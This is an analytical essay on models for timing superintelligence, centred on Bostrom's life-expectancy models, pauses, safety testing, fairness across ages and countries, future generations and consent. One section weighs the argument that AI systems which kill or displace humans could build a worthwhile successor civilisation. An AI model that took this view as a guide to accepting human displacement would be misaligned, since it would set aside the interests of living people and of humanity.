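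The simple version also has no growth without AI, which exaggerates what people lose by switching it off. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. In one of his cases, this shortens the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15. With logarithmic utility and a 2% discount rate, the same change lowers the break-even risk for 10% growth from about 1.7% a year to 1.1%. The discount rate no longer cancels out, because extinction would now also destroy the growth people could have had without AI.

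Houlden then tests a six-month pause, assuming that AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If the pause cuts that risk by a twentieth, it raises welfare only when utility has little curvature and the discount rate is low. If it cuts the risk by a tenth, the discount rate need not be low, but utility must still have little curvature. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, and the losses in the other cases are around 0.4% or less. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but in August 2025 he reported an error in the code. Some pauses that the original calculation missed are worthwhile in the corrected version.

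Jones also points out that his planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to rebuild or have children, and on their view all of his cut-offs are too high.

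## Existing people and the timing of superintelligence: Bostrom's model

Jones's model assumes the same danger however long people wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) instead assumes that the danger shrinks as safety research advances. He asks when launching superintelligence would give the people now alive the longest expected lives. His models leave out everyone who might be born later, though he told readers of the paper's forum copy that he doesn't claim this is the right moral view overall.

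Bostrom compares the choice of whether and when to develop superintelligence to a patient's choice about risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation can't die during surgery but will soon die of the disease. A patient who postpones it may get a better surgeon, but may also die while waiting.

### Launch now or never

The simplest version allows only two choices, launching immediately or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. He also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone at once.

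If x is the chance of failure, launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

If success added only 20 years, people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, and the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If each year of life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case and 66.7% in the 60-year case.

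The 97% figure is a result about life expectancy. One of Bostrom's tables is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", but he told a reader of the forum copy that calling a 97% risk acceptable could be highly misleading. If launching had a 96% chance of killing everybody that day, it would still give an average of 56 years of life, compared with 40 without it. Most people would refuse that gamble with their own lives. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting until the launch is safer.

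### How long to wait

In the next version people can postpone the launch. Each year of waiting, some of them die of ordinary causes, while safety research lowers the chance that the launch fails. Bostrom writes the expected years of life from a launch at time t as

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

- m₀ is the yearly hazard of death before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
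- p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today.
- r is the rate at which that chance falls.

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. Bostrom's formulas then give an expected 700 years for launching at once and about 899 for the best wait, which is about 9.5 years. These figures are not Bostrom's own. His tables use a drop of exactly 10% each year, which is slightly faster, and give a best wait of 9.4 years.

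After 9.5 years of waiting, the risk of catastrophe is still 19%. Another year would raise the chance of success by about 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each would lose an 81% chance of a very long life, which amounts to a loss of about 2 points. The extra year of ordinary life makes up the difference, so the gains and losses balance at this point, and waiting any longer is a net loss.

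The break-even risk for launching under this rule doesn't depend on how dangerous the technology was at the start. This answers a reader of the forum copy who worried that a model that always recommends waiting three years would say so again every year, and the launch would never come. If safety improves as expected, the remaining wait gets shorter, and the launch date is pushed back only if progress stalls.

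Launching on exactly the best date also matters fairly little. In the example, waiting either five or 15 years gives about 866 expected years, only 4% less than the best wait. Another reader calculated that with a starting risk of 20%, giving up a tenth of one's life expectancy would delay the launch to 11 years from now instead of eight months. People who put even a little weight on later generations might therefore choose a much longer wait.

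Here are some of Bostrom's results without discounting, also from the forum copy:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

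(The table in the paper has 14.3 years in the top right cell as well, but a reader found that it should be 31.4, and the formula agrees.)

In Bostrom's model, the best delay is short when safety improves very fast, because the work is soon done. It can also be short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. A delay of decades is best only when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow but still useful.

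Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) had already weighed the danger of launching against the danger of waiting, but with a background risk in place of the ordinary deaths in Bostrom's model. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If that hazard were a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI ends civilisation (an invented figure), the best wait in the example would be about 39 years, and the remaining risk at launch would be about 1%. Most of the urgency in Bostrom's model comes from the deaths of individuals.

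### Why discounting can change direction

Bostrom next adds a discount rate for people who simply care less about later years of their own lives. He also lets life after the launch be better than life now. In the example, the best wait and the risk at launch become:

| Discount rate | Life after launch equally good | Life after launch ten times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 years (19% risk) | 9.2 years (20% risk) |
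| 3% | 11.6 years (16% risk) | 4.0 years (34% risk) |

Discounting lengthens the wait in one column and more than halves it in the other. (Bostrom's slightly faster safety progress gives 11.3 and 4.1 years in the bottom row.)

Without discounting, delaying superintelligence by a year postpones the long life that follows a successful launch but doesn't shorten it, so the loss is the chance of dying before the launch. With discounting, the postponement is itself a loss, which favours launching sooner.

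But discounting also shrinks what a launch can add. At 3% a year, the 1,400 expected years of life after a successful launch count as about 33, and the 40 expected without one count as about 18. Success then makes a life less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times as valuable. Someone with less to gain should take less risk with the life they already have, which favours launching later.

If a year of life after the launch is no better than a year before it, the smaller gain from success matters more than the loss from postponing it, and people should wait longer. If a year after the launch is ten times as good, success still makes a life about 18 times as valuable at a 3% discount rate, so the loss from postponing it matters more.

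The change of direction doesn't need a tenfold improvement. By Bostrom's formula, it happens when life after the launch is better than life now by a factor of

1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r

With safety improving at 10% a year, that is only 1.24, and at 1% a year it is about 3.4. His tables fit this. In the cases where life becomes twice as good and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% and then 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 6.7 and then 5.7 years. When the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, the same increases lengthen it from 21.9 to 27.1 and then 31.4 years.

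In the example, even an unlimited improvement in quality of life wouldn't justify launching at once. At a 3% discount rate, the best wait would still be about 3.4 years, because people who want to reach a wonderful future also want to survive the launch.

### Aversion to gambling with years

The calculations so far treat a 1,400-year life as worth 35 times as much as a 40-year life. Many people would value the first extra decades more than the later centuries. Bostrom allows for this by making the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, a mid-range figure from health economics studies.

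This makes people slightly more cautious. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the best wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years if the starting risk is 50%, and from zero to 1.1 years if it is 20%.

Bostrom's model assumes mild risk aversion. He remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them. Someone with his power of 0.74 would also refuse that coin flip, but would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling the value of the rest of their life, a gamble most people would probably refuse.

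With a more cautious power of 0.5, people would accept at most a 29% chance of death for the same gain, but the 8.4-year wait lengthens only to about ten years. Waiting is risky for them too, because they may die of something else before the launch. Greater caution would therefore matter most in choosing between launching now and waiting a few years.

### A short pause once the system exists

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Bostrom therefore separates the time before developers have a system they could deploy from any deliberate pause afterwards. Until that system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once it does, they can test it under controlled conditions, change it and use it to help with their work. He expects rapid progress at first, which soon slows as they solve the easier problems.

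One of his eight scenarios makes these assumptions:

| Period | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 5% |
| First months with the system | 0.3 years | 70% |
| The next year | 1 year | 25% |
| The years after that | 5 years | 5% |
| Later | No end | 2% |

The best pause after the system exists depends on how dangerous a launch would be today and on how many people are dying in the meantime. These results, from the forum copy, use a 3% discount rate and the mild risk aversion described above:

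| Starting risk | Death rate stays at 1 in 40 | Death rate doubles during the pause | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | None | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 7.4 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 1.3 years | 13.6 years |

A pause at this point is attractive because it improves safety a lot in a short time. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, while the remaining risk falls by less than a quarter over the next five.

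The figure of 1.3 years recurs because the two fast periods end at that point. Bostrom chose their lengths without data, so his results support pausing for as long as safety work is going unusually well, not for any particular length of time. If fast progress lasted three years, the recommended pause would often be longer.

In the same scenario, Bostrom also considers what happens if people can shorten the five years before the system exists. With a starting risk of 50%, the best policy in the model is to skip those years completely but still pause for 1.3 years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Skipping the early years would raise the risk at launch from about 20% to 26%, but in the model, getting the benefits five years sooner outweighs the added risk.

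That advice depends on the pause at the end. If developers rush to build the system and competition then prevents them from pausing, they get the extra danger without the burst of safety work. Bostrom recognises that the leading developer is now only a few months ahead. A decision-maker who doubts that anyone will pause later has a stronger reason to slow down earlier.

### Tests instead of a fixed date

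People won't know the exact risk when the system arrives. In another version of the model, Bostrom assumes seven equally likely values for it, ranging from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by a further fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. Researchers can use such tests to identify a very dangerous system, but not to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

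Under the best policy, the system launches sooner after it passes a test and later after it fails one. In the scenario above, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, where the system already exists and progress stays at 10% a year for longer, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%.

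Bostrom's planner, like Acemoglu and Lensman's, can learn while waiting, but the information comes from safety work as well as from the passing of time. Safety tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change the date when a system fails.

### Too many deaths during a short wait

A hazard of 1 in 40 implies that 2.5% of people die every year, or about 205 million. Bostrom puts the actual number at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the population. His hazard gives the right average for the years people have left but the wrong timing for their deaths, because most people die in old age and the model applies the same risk of death every year.

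The model therefore overstates deaths in the first year of waiting by a factor of more than three. If the death rate were 0.76% throughout, the best wait in the example would rise from 9.5 to about 21 years, and the shortest wait in the discounting table from four to about seven years. These longer waits are too long, because the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged before the launch. The best waits should lie between the two sets of figures.

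The pauses in the phased model are probably too short for the same reason. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years at a death rate of 1 in 40 and 6.3 years at a rate of 1 in 1,400. The actual death rate is between those two. (For people who are already old or ill, 1 in 40 may be too low, and an earlier launch would suit them better.)

### How much depends on the 1,400 years

Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because the figure assumes that people would still die from accidents, infections and suicide as often as healthy 20-year-olds do today. A reader of the forum copy objected that a figure of a million or a billion years would make the model recommend an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom replied that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily".

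That isn't so once people can wait. In the running example, with the original death rate and no change in quality, the formula gives these results:

| Average life after a successful launch | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 20.1 years | 22.3 years |
| 100 years | 14.3 years | 16.4 years |
| 200 years | 11.4 years | 13.5 years |
| 1,400 years | 9.5 years | 11.6 years |
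| Unlimited | 9.2 years | 11.3 years |

Extending life beyond a few centuries hardly changes how long people should want to wait for superintelligence, because those who could live forever would also lose more in a catastrophe. The difference between 60 years and 200 matters far more. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure many diseases but not stop ageing should want to wait about twice as long as Bostrom's figure implies.

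In this model, as in Jones's, the death rate falls immediately after launch. If the cures took 20 years to arrive, the best wait without discounting would rise only from 9.5 to 9.6 years, because an earlier launch would still make every cure arrive sooner. At a 3% discount rate, the best wait would rise from 11.6 to about 19 years.

### Other routes to longer life

Waiting loses fewer lives if people can live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that arrives within five years and slows age-related decline by 90%. Most people could then expect to be alive in 50 years, so it might make sense to postpone the launch that long. The treatment needn't exist yet, as long as people are confident that it is coming.

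If other medicine halved the death rate, from 1 in 40 to 1 in 80, the best wait in the running example would rise from 9.5 to about 15.6 years. The last column of the pause table shows a more extreme case, in which the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system exists. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% would lengthen the pause for an 80% starting risk further, from 7.4 to 22.2 years.

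A reader of the forum copy objected that Bostrom explores many rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is. The criticism is fair because the main results assume there won't be one. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a later launch but said that technical progress has been slow. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause as late as possible.

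Readers also proposed cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, people preserved before the launch could still benefit from it. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, but so few sign up that cryonics can't do much for the average life expectancy in his model, even though it might help an individual.

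### A single launch with two outcomes

Bostrom treats the launch as one event, though he acknowledges that superintelligence might arrive through many small improvements and deployments. He expects the same trade-offs to apply in that case. The broad pattern probably would hold, but the length of the wait may differ. People could use a moderately capable system for medical research while holding back a more dangerous one. They would get part of the benefit during the wait and have less reason to hurry towards the last step.

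Gradual deployment could also be worse than the model assumes if using a dangerous system carries a risk every month, as in Gan's models. The column of Bostrom's table where the death rate doubles covers a similar case, and the best pauses are shorter.

In the model, a launch either gives everyone a long life or kills everyone. Bostrom notes that some people might survive even if a hostile superintelligence took over, which would raise the tolerable risk of losing control. Some readers of the forum copy worried instead that a few powerful people might control the technology and keep everyone else in lasting servitude. A long life under those conditions could be worse than death. Adding this outcome to the model would favour a longer wait if waiting made the outcome less likely.

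### If safety work stalls

These results don't show how fast the risk would actually fall. Bostrom tries yearly rates of decline from zero to 99%. With a 50% starting risk and no discounting, the model's best choice is to launch immediately at a rate of 1%, wait 9.4 years at 10%, and wait 3.9 years at 50%. People who agree about today's risk can therefore disagree about whether to wait at all if they expect it to fall at different rates.

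The recommendation to launch immediately at a 50% risk follows from the model's assumptions, though it looks reckless. If safety improves by only 1% a year while 2.5% of people die each year, the population loses more expected life by waiting than it gains. Many people would conclude that they should first find a better way to do safety research, but the model excludes that option because it fixes the rate of safety progress in advance.

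The model also assumes that more work could eventually remove almost all the risk. Suppose instead that half of the original 50% risk comes from problems that waiting won't solve, while the other half still falls by 10% a year. The best wait then drops from 9.5 to about 5.5 years, with a 39% risk at launch. Someone who finds a 39% risk unacceptable should reject the launch rather than conclude that it should happen sooner.

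### Ways a pause could misfire

Bostrom says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, partly because nobody can simply choose the launch date. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides postponing benefits:

- **Bad timing.** A pause comes too early and makes people less willing to pause later. Or governments ignore the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and people stop listening.
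- **Bad rules.** Companies spend their time on paperwork that doesn't reduce the danger. An exemption for national security moves the work into the military. Enforcement requires a powerful system of control, which could lead towards totalitarianism.
- **Rivals.** Development moves to less careful companies or countries, the parties to a treaty cheat or accuse each other of cheating, or the campaign alerts governments to how valuable the technology is and speeds up their race.
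- **Politics and the economy.** A recession makes people more hostile to each other, some campaigners turn to violence, or AI companies close ranks against safety researchers.
- **What happens during and after the pause.** People remain exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so progress jumps when the pause ends. Or the pause never ends.

A reader of the forum copy calls most of these strawmen, arguing that several describe a pause that failed and that the possibility of failure doesn't make racing ahead any safer. This is true, but anyone choosing a policy has to consider how it might fail. A pause with a 40% chance of moving development to a less careful country is worth less than one with a 5% chance.

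Some of the reader's other answers are better. One is that governments control nuclear material without having become totalitarian, and that large data centres are, for now, no harder to monitor. That answer would weaken if dangerous models could run on ordinary computers, a possibility Bostrom mentions. The reader also thinks 2026 is no longer too early for a pause, but in Bostrom's model a pause before the system exists still achieves less per year than one afterwards.

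The argument that better AI would reduce other dangers is weak as it stands, because it assumes that the better AI is safe. The reader is less convincing about the economy. Countries did prosper before advanced AI, but suddenly stopping very large investments can still cause a recession. In Bayesian Investor's median case, American shares fall by more than a quarter. Bostrom's further claim, that a recession could lead to tribal conflict, is much more speculative.

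The reader would also stop work on chips and algorithms to prevent a jump in progress after the pause. That might work, but it would forgo more benefits and be harder to enforce. The reader answers the fear of a permanent ban by saying that governments would lift the pause once there was a consensus to do so, but a consensus might never form. Bostrom points out that the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

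Bostrom grants that a campaign could also have good side effects, since even an unsuccessful one could lead governments to spend more on safety as a compromise.

The dangers of a pause also depend on who pauses. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use some of its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more of the risks he lists. A worldwide ban could stop development from moving elsewhere but would be the most likely to become permanent.

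If American and Chinese projects were level, neither could stop alone without falling behind. Bostrom suggests that both might suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. Gan's illustrative estimate for such an agreement is 18.9 months, which is long enough for a pause of 1.3 years but not for one of six years.

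## Who gains, who loses and who is asked

Bostrom's model gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. Real people's chances differ greatly, so a delay that lengthens one person's expected life can shorten another's.

### The same delay at 20 and at 80

Suppose launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and waiting five years would cut the risk to 10% (both figures are invented). A healthy 20-year-old would have a 0.35% chance of dying during the wait, at the death rate Bostrom uses for that group. An 80-year-old would have roughly a 28% chance, based on recent American life tables.

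| | Healthy 20-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying during the delay | 0.35% | about 28% |
| Chance of surviving an immediate launch | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of surviving both the delay and a later launch | 89.7% | 64.8% |
| Effect of the delay | +9.7 points | −15.2 points |
| Cut in risk needed to break even | 0.28 points | impossible |

The last entry is "impossible" because only 72% of 80-year-olds live another five years. Even if the delay removed the danger completely, they would have a better chance with an immediate launch. Illness has the same effect as age. A 30-year-old with a disease that kills 28% of patients within five years faces the same odds as an 80-year-old.

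Young people lose more as the delay gets longer. American actuarial figures for 2019 give a 25-year-old man a 4.3% chance of dying before 45. A 20-year delay would therefore have to cut the 20% risk by about 3.6 points to be worthwhile for him.

The table counts only the chance of surviving, which makes sense if life after a successful launch is very long. If success would give an 80-year-old fewer than about 28 more years, the delay is better for them too, because they can expect to live 4.3 years while they wait.

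The pattern also changes if cures come long after the launch. If they take 20 years, hardly any 80-year-olds will live to receive them, even without the delay, so an early launch brings people that age mostly danger. The delay then hurts people in their sixties most, because a 65-year-old American has about an even chance of living 20 more years but less than a one-in-three chance of living 25.

People also care about each other. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

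### Priority to the worst off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and those who are old or ill can't wait for better odds.

How much earlier depends on how much extra weight the worse off get. Take nine healthy 20-year-olds and one 80-year-old, with the risks in the table. The delay raises the young people's chances by a total of 87 points and lowers the old person's by 15. Delay is therefore better unless the 80-year-old's interests count nearly six times as much as each young person's. Bostrom doesn't propose any weights, so his argument shows that priority for the worse off favors an earlier date, but not by how much.

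It also requires a way of deciding who is worse off. Bostrom considers four ways to rank people by years of life:

| What counts | Who is worse off | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Years left to live | The old and the ill | Earlier |
| Years already lived | The young | Later |
| Total length of life | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
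| Reaching about 70 (the "full cup") | People who might die before 70 | Much later |

Bostrom rejects ranking people by the years they have already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because he or she has lived fewer years.

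Ranking people by the total length of their lives treats these two equally. In rich countries, Bostrom thinks the worst off by this measure are people now around 80, who will have the shortest total lives. If life expectancy keeps rising as it has recently, today's children will benefit from decades of medical progress and live longer than their grandparents, while anyone who has reached 100 has already lived longer than most. In poor countries, many children die in infancy, so newborns may also count as badly off.

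A breakthrough in longevity medicine would widen these differences. If doctors learned 20 years from now how to greatly extend life without superintelligence, people who died before then would be far worse off than those who lived to benefit. A prioritarian would give extra weight to the people likely to miss the breakthrough, which favours an earlier launch. But the breakthrough would also give everyone who expects to reach it a reason to wait, as the previous section explained.

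The "full cup" view reverses the argument for speed. On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. A failed launch would take about 50 valuable years from a 20-year-old and almost none from an 80-year-old. A successful launch would add little for either, apart from a better quality of life.

At current American death rates, a 20-year-old can expect to live about 46 of the 50 years before 70. Preventing every death before 70 would add fewer than four years to that, so by a rough calculation, a launch would be worth a risk of at most about 7% if quality of life stayed the same. Bostrom's simplest model, which assumed 1,400-year lives, put the maximum acceptable risk at 97%.

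Bostrom rejects the full cup too. He thinks people find it attractive because old age now brings pain, loneliness and declining health, all of which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. People who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to keep that time.

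This is good evidence that life after 80 still has value for the people living it, but it doesn't settle who should come first. Someone can accept that an 80-year-old badly wants another decade and still think a 20-year-old, who hasn't yet had a normal lifespan, has the stronger claim. Philosophers call this the "fair innings" view. Bostrom remarks that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years.

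### Whether poor countries would benefit in time

Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap in remaining life expectancy is smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom reports that it persists. Poor people therefore tend to die sooner as well as live in worse conditions, which he counts as a further reason for speed.

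His argument assumes that they would get the benefits. A catastrophe would reach every country at once, but a treatment spreads only as fast as people can make it, pay for it and deliver it. Effective combination therapy for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, yet ten years later most Africans who needed it still did not have it. In his estimate for a pause in science, Clancy assumed that new technology takes 54 years to spread from the leading economies to the average person.

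In Bostrom's simplest model, a launch that raises people's remaining years from 40 to 60 is worth a risk of up to 33%. If the benefits took 54 years to reach a poor country, only about a quarter of the people now living there would receive them, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 11%. It would fall much less, from 97% to about 90%, if the launch gave people 1,400-year lives.

A long lag before the poor get access to new treatments badly weakens the argument for launching superintelligence early for their sake, unless the medical gains are enormous. Superintelligence might shorten the lag by making treatments cheap and easy to produce, and advice on a phone could spread much faster than a drug. But the owners of the technology could keep it expensive or sell it to allies first. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others but does not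 examine the question in his paper. Anyone who supports an early launch for the sake of the poor should therefore explain how the poor would get access.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. Using conservative assumptions, he estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10²³ people. Each second of delay in settling it would then mean the loss of about 100 trillion possible lives.

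Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the future's potential value, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay. On this view, the deaths during a ten-year pause hardly affect whether to pause, provided the pause reduces the risk.

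Bostrom made a similar point in terms of lives in 2013. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking this claim literally. He now has the same worry about Bostrom's paper on superintelligence, which leaves out future people.

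Many opponents of a pause reject a method that makes 8 billion living people negligible beside 10²³ possible ones. Their objection is a reason to give possible people less weight, but even a small weight can decide the result. If each possible person counted a billionth as much as a living one, 10²³ of them would still outweigh everyone alive by more than 10,000 to one. To avoid this conclusion, one has to ignore possible people, cap their total weight, or refuse to calculate with such large numbers.

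Binder finds a smaller gap between the interests of humanity and those of individuals. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, it can be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Binder therefore worries that spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer.

A person-affecting view needn't ignore the future either, because people alive today care about it. Readers of the forum copy objected that Bostrom leaves out the wishes living people have for their children and for humanity's survival. He agreed that people have such wishes and said that studying which launch dates minimise extinction risk was work for later.

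It isn't clear how strong these wishes are. Some readers pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens and often leave debts to later ones. Another reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. But people can care more about those alive now without being indifferent to extinction, and Bostrom's models include no concern for extinction beyond the deaths of existing people.

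### Would AI successors make up for the loss?

Another reply to *Astronomical Waste* is that future lives matter enormously, but an AI catastrophe would not prevent them. AI systems that killed or displaced humans might go on to build a civilisation themselves, whereas an asteroid that killed all complex life would leave nobody to build one. An impartial utilitarian wants as much welfare as possible, whoever has it, and so should count the AI systems' welfare like anyone else's if they had experiences or preferences that mattered morally.

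According to this argument, people who would wait millions of years to avoid an AI takeover are expressing a preference for the human species, because every generation dies and is replaced by another anyway. The remaining concern is harm to people alive now, who would die in a takeover but might also miss out on a cure during a delay.

Supporters of the argument accept that it might not hold if AI systems are not conscious, suffer terribly, or care less than humans do about others' welfare. But they complain that people who favour delay rarely offer evidence for any of these.

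The answers fall into three groups:

- **Consciousness.** Nobody knows whether AI systems have or will have morally important experiences. Supporters of the argument reply that many people who worry about AI accept theories of mind on which a computer could be conscious, and that the usual story of a takeover assumes systems with preferences of their own.
- **Shared values.** Children inherit their parents' genes and culture, so the next generation will care about many of the same things. AI systems might not. The reply is that developers train these systems on human writing, so their values needn't be arbitrary.
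- **Loyalty.** Some people simply value human civilisation more and say so. They also think that the living have obligations to earlier and later generations and no right to hand the future to machines.

Anyone who defends delay by appealing to loyalty accepts that the case for it isn't purely impartial, which is all the original argument was meant to show. Loyalty can still be reasonable, since most people also favour their own families.

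The successor argument has a more serious numerical problem, because it makes future people irrelevant only if an AI civilisation and a human one would be almost exactly equal in expected value. If an AI civilisation would be worth 99% as much as a human one, losing humanity would destroy 1% of the future's value. Cutting the risk of that loss by one percentage point would still be worth 100,000 years of delay, compared with 10 million if the AI civilisation were worth nothing. Supporters say an AI civilisation could as easily be better as worse, so we should suspend judgement. But anyone who sees even a modest chance that AI systems feel nothing, and no equal chance that they would do much better than humans, should expect a large loss.

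Supporters also suggest that most people care more about their own lives than about the species. They imagine a choice between a century in utopia, after which everyone dies painlessly and aliens inherit the Earth, and two miserable years, after which everyone dies painfully and new humans replace them. Most people would probably choose the utopia. But the other option is so bad for the living that rejecting it is weak evidence of how much people value humanity's survival.

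### Harming a patient or failing to help one

The sums so far give equal weight to a death from misuse and a death from a missing cure. Many people think killing is worse than failing to save, so it matters whether a government that holds back medical AI harms patients or only withholds a benefit.

A government ban on AI development may harm the people AI would have helped. The strongest argument that it does compares the government to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. The patient dies of the disease, but the gunman prevented the operation that would have saved them. A ban also uses force to stop people who are willing to help. On this view, a company that chooses not to build a model is more like someone who never became a surgeon.

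Those who disagree argue that patients have no claim to discoveries that nobody has made yet. The test is whether the patients were entitled to the treatment, not whether anyone used force. If someone forces a scientist to retire a year before finding a cure, the scientist has a grievance, but few people would say that the future patients could sue. By contrast, a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient, even though nobody uses force.

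The surgeon example also leaves out the danger to everyone else. If an operation had a one-in-ten chance of blowing up the hospital, stopping it would be a tragedy for the patient, but the people in the other beds could reasonably demand that it be stopped. This danger to others is the best reason to doubt that a well-founded restriction wrongs the patients who lose by it, though it does not support a restriction that protects nobody.

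The distinction can reverse a result. In the earlier death count, a ten-year pause lost 680 million lives and saved 82 million in expectation. If causing a death is more than 8.3 times as bad as failing to prevent one, and a pause only fails to prevent deaths, the pause is better. If a pause also causes the deaths of those who go without cures, the multiplier applies to both numbers and the pause is still worse.

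Bostrom also relies on a similar distinction. A reader of the forum copy observed that his simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for centuries. Almost everyone would find that bargain monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing a random share of the population may differ morally from letting technological progress continue, even if the measured outcomes are the same. He added that a lottery over who dies would leave people with extremely unequal lives.

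This reply works better for a government that declines to ban AI than for a company that launches it. The company would be doing something that might kill everyone, so calling its decision "allowing progress" seems too generous.

### Asking everyone

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines you and two close relatives in a taxi that has to stop at a rising drawbridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, and the driver would need the passengers' permission to try.

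Five minutes is a trivial benefit, and supporters of speed think far more is at stake. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack and the wait would raise their chance of dying by ten percentage points. Jumping gives each of the four people a 1% chance of dying, or 0.04 expected deaths in total, while waiting adds 0.1. Jumping would now save lives on average, but the two healthy passengers might still refuse. We can't decide whether the driver may overrule them just by adding up the risks.

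Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement to superintelligence would amount to a ban. He asks instead for the informed consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all. He also doubts, though he offers no survey evidence, that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

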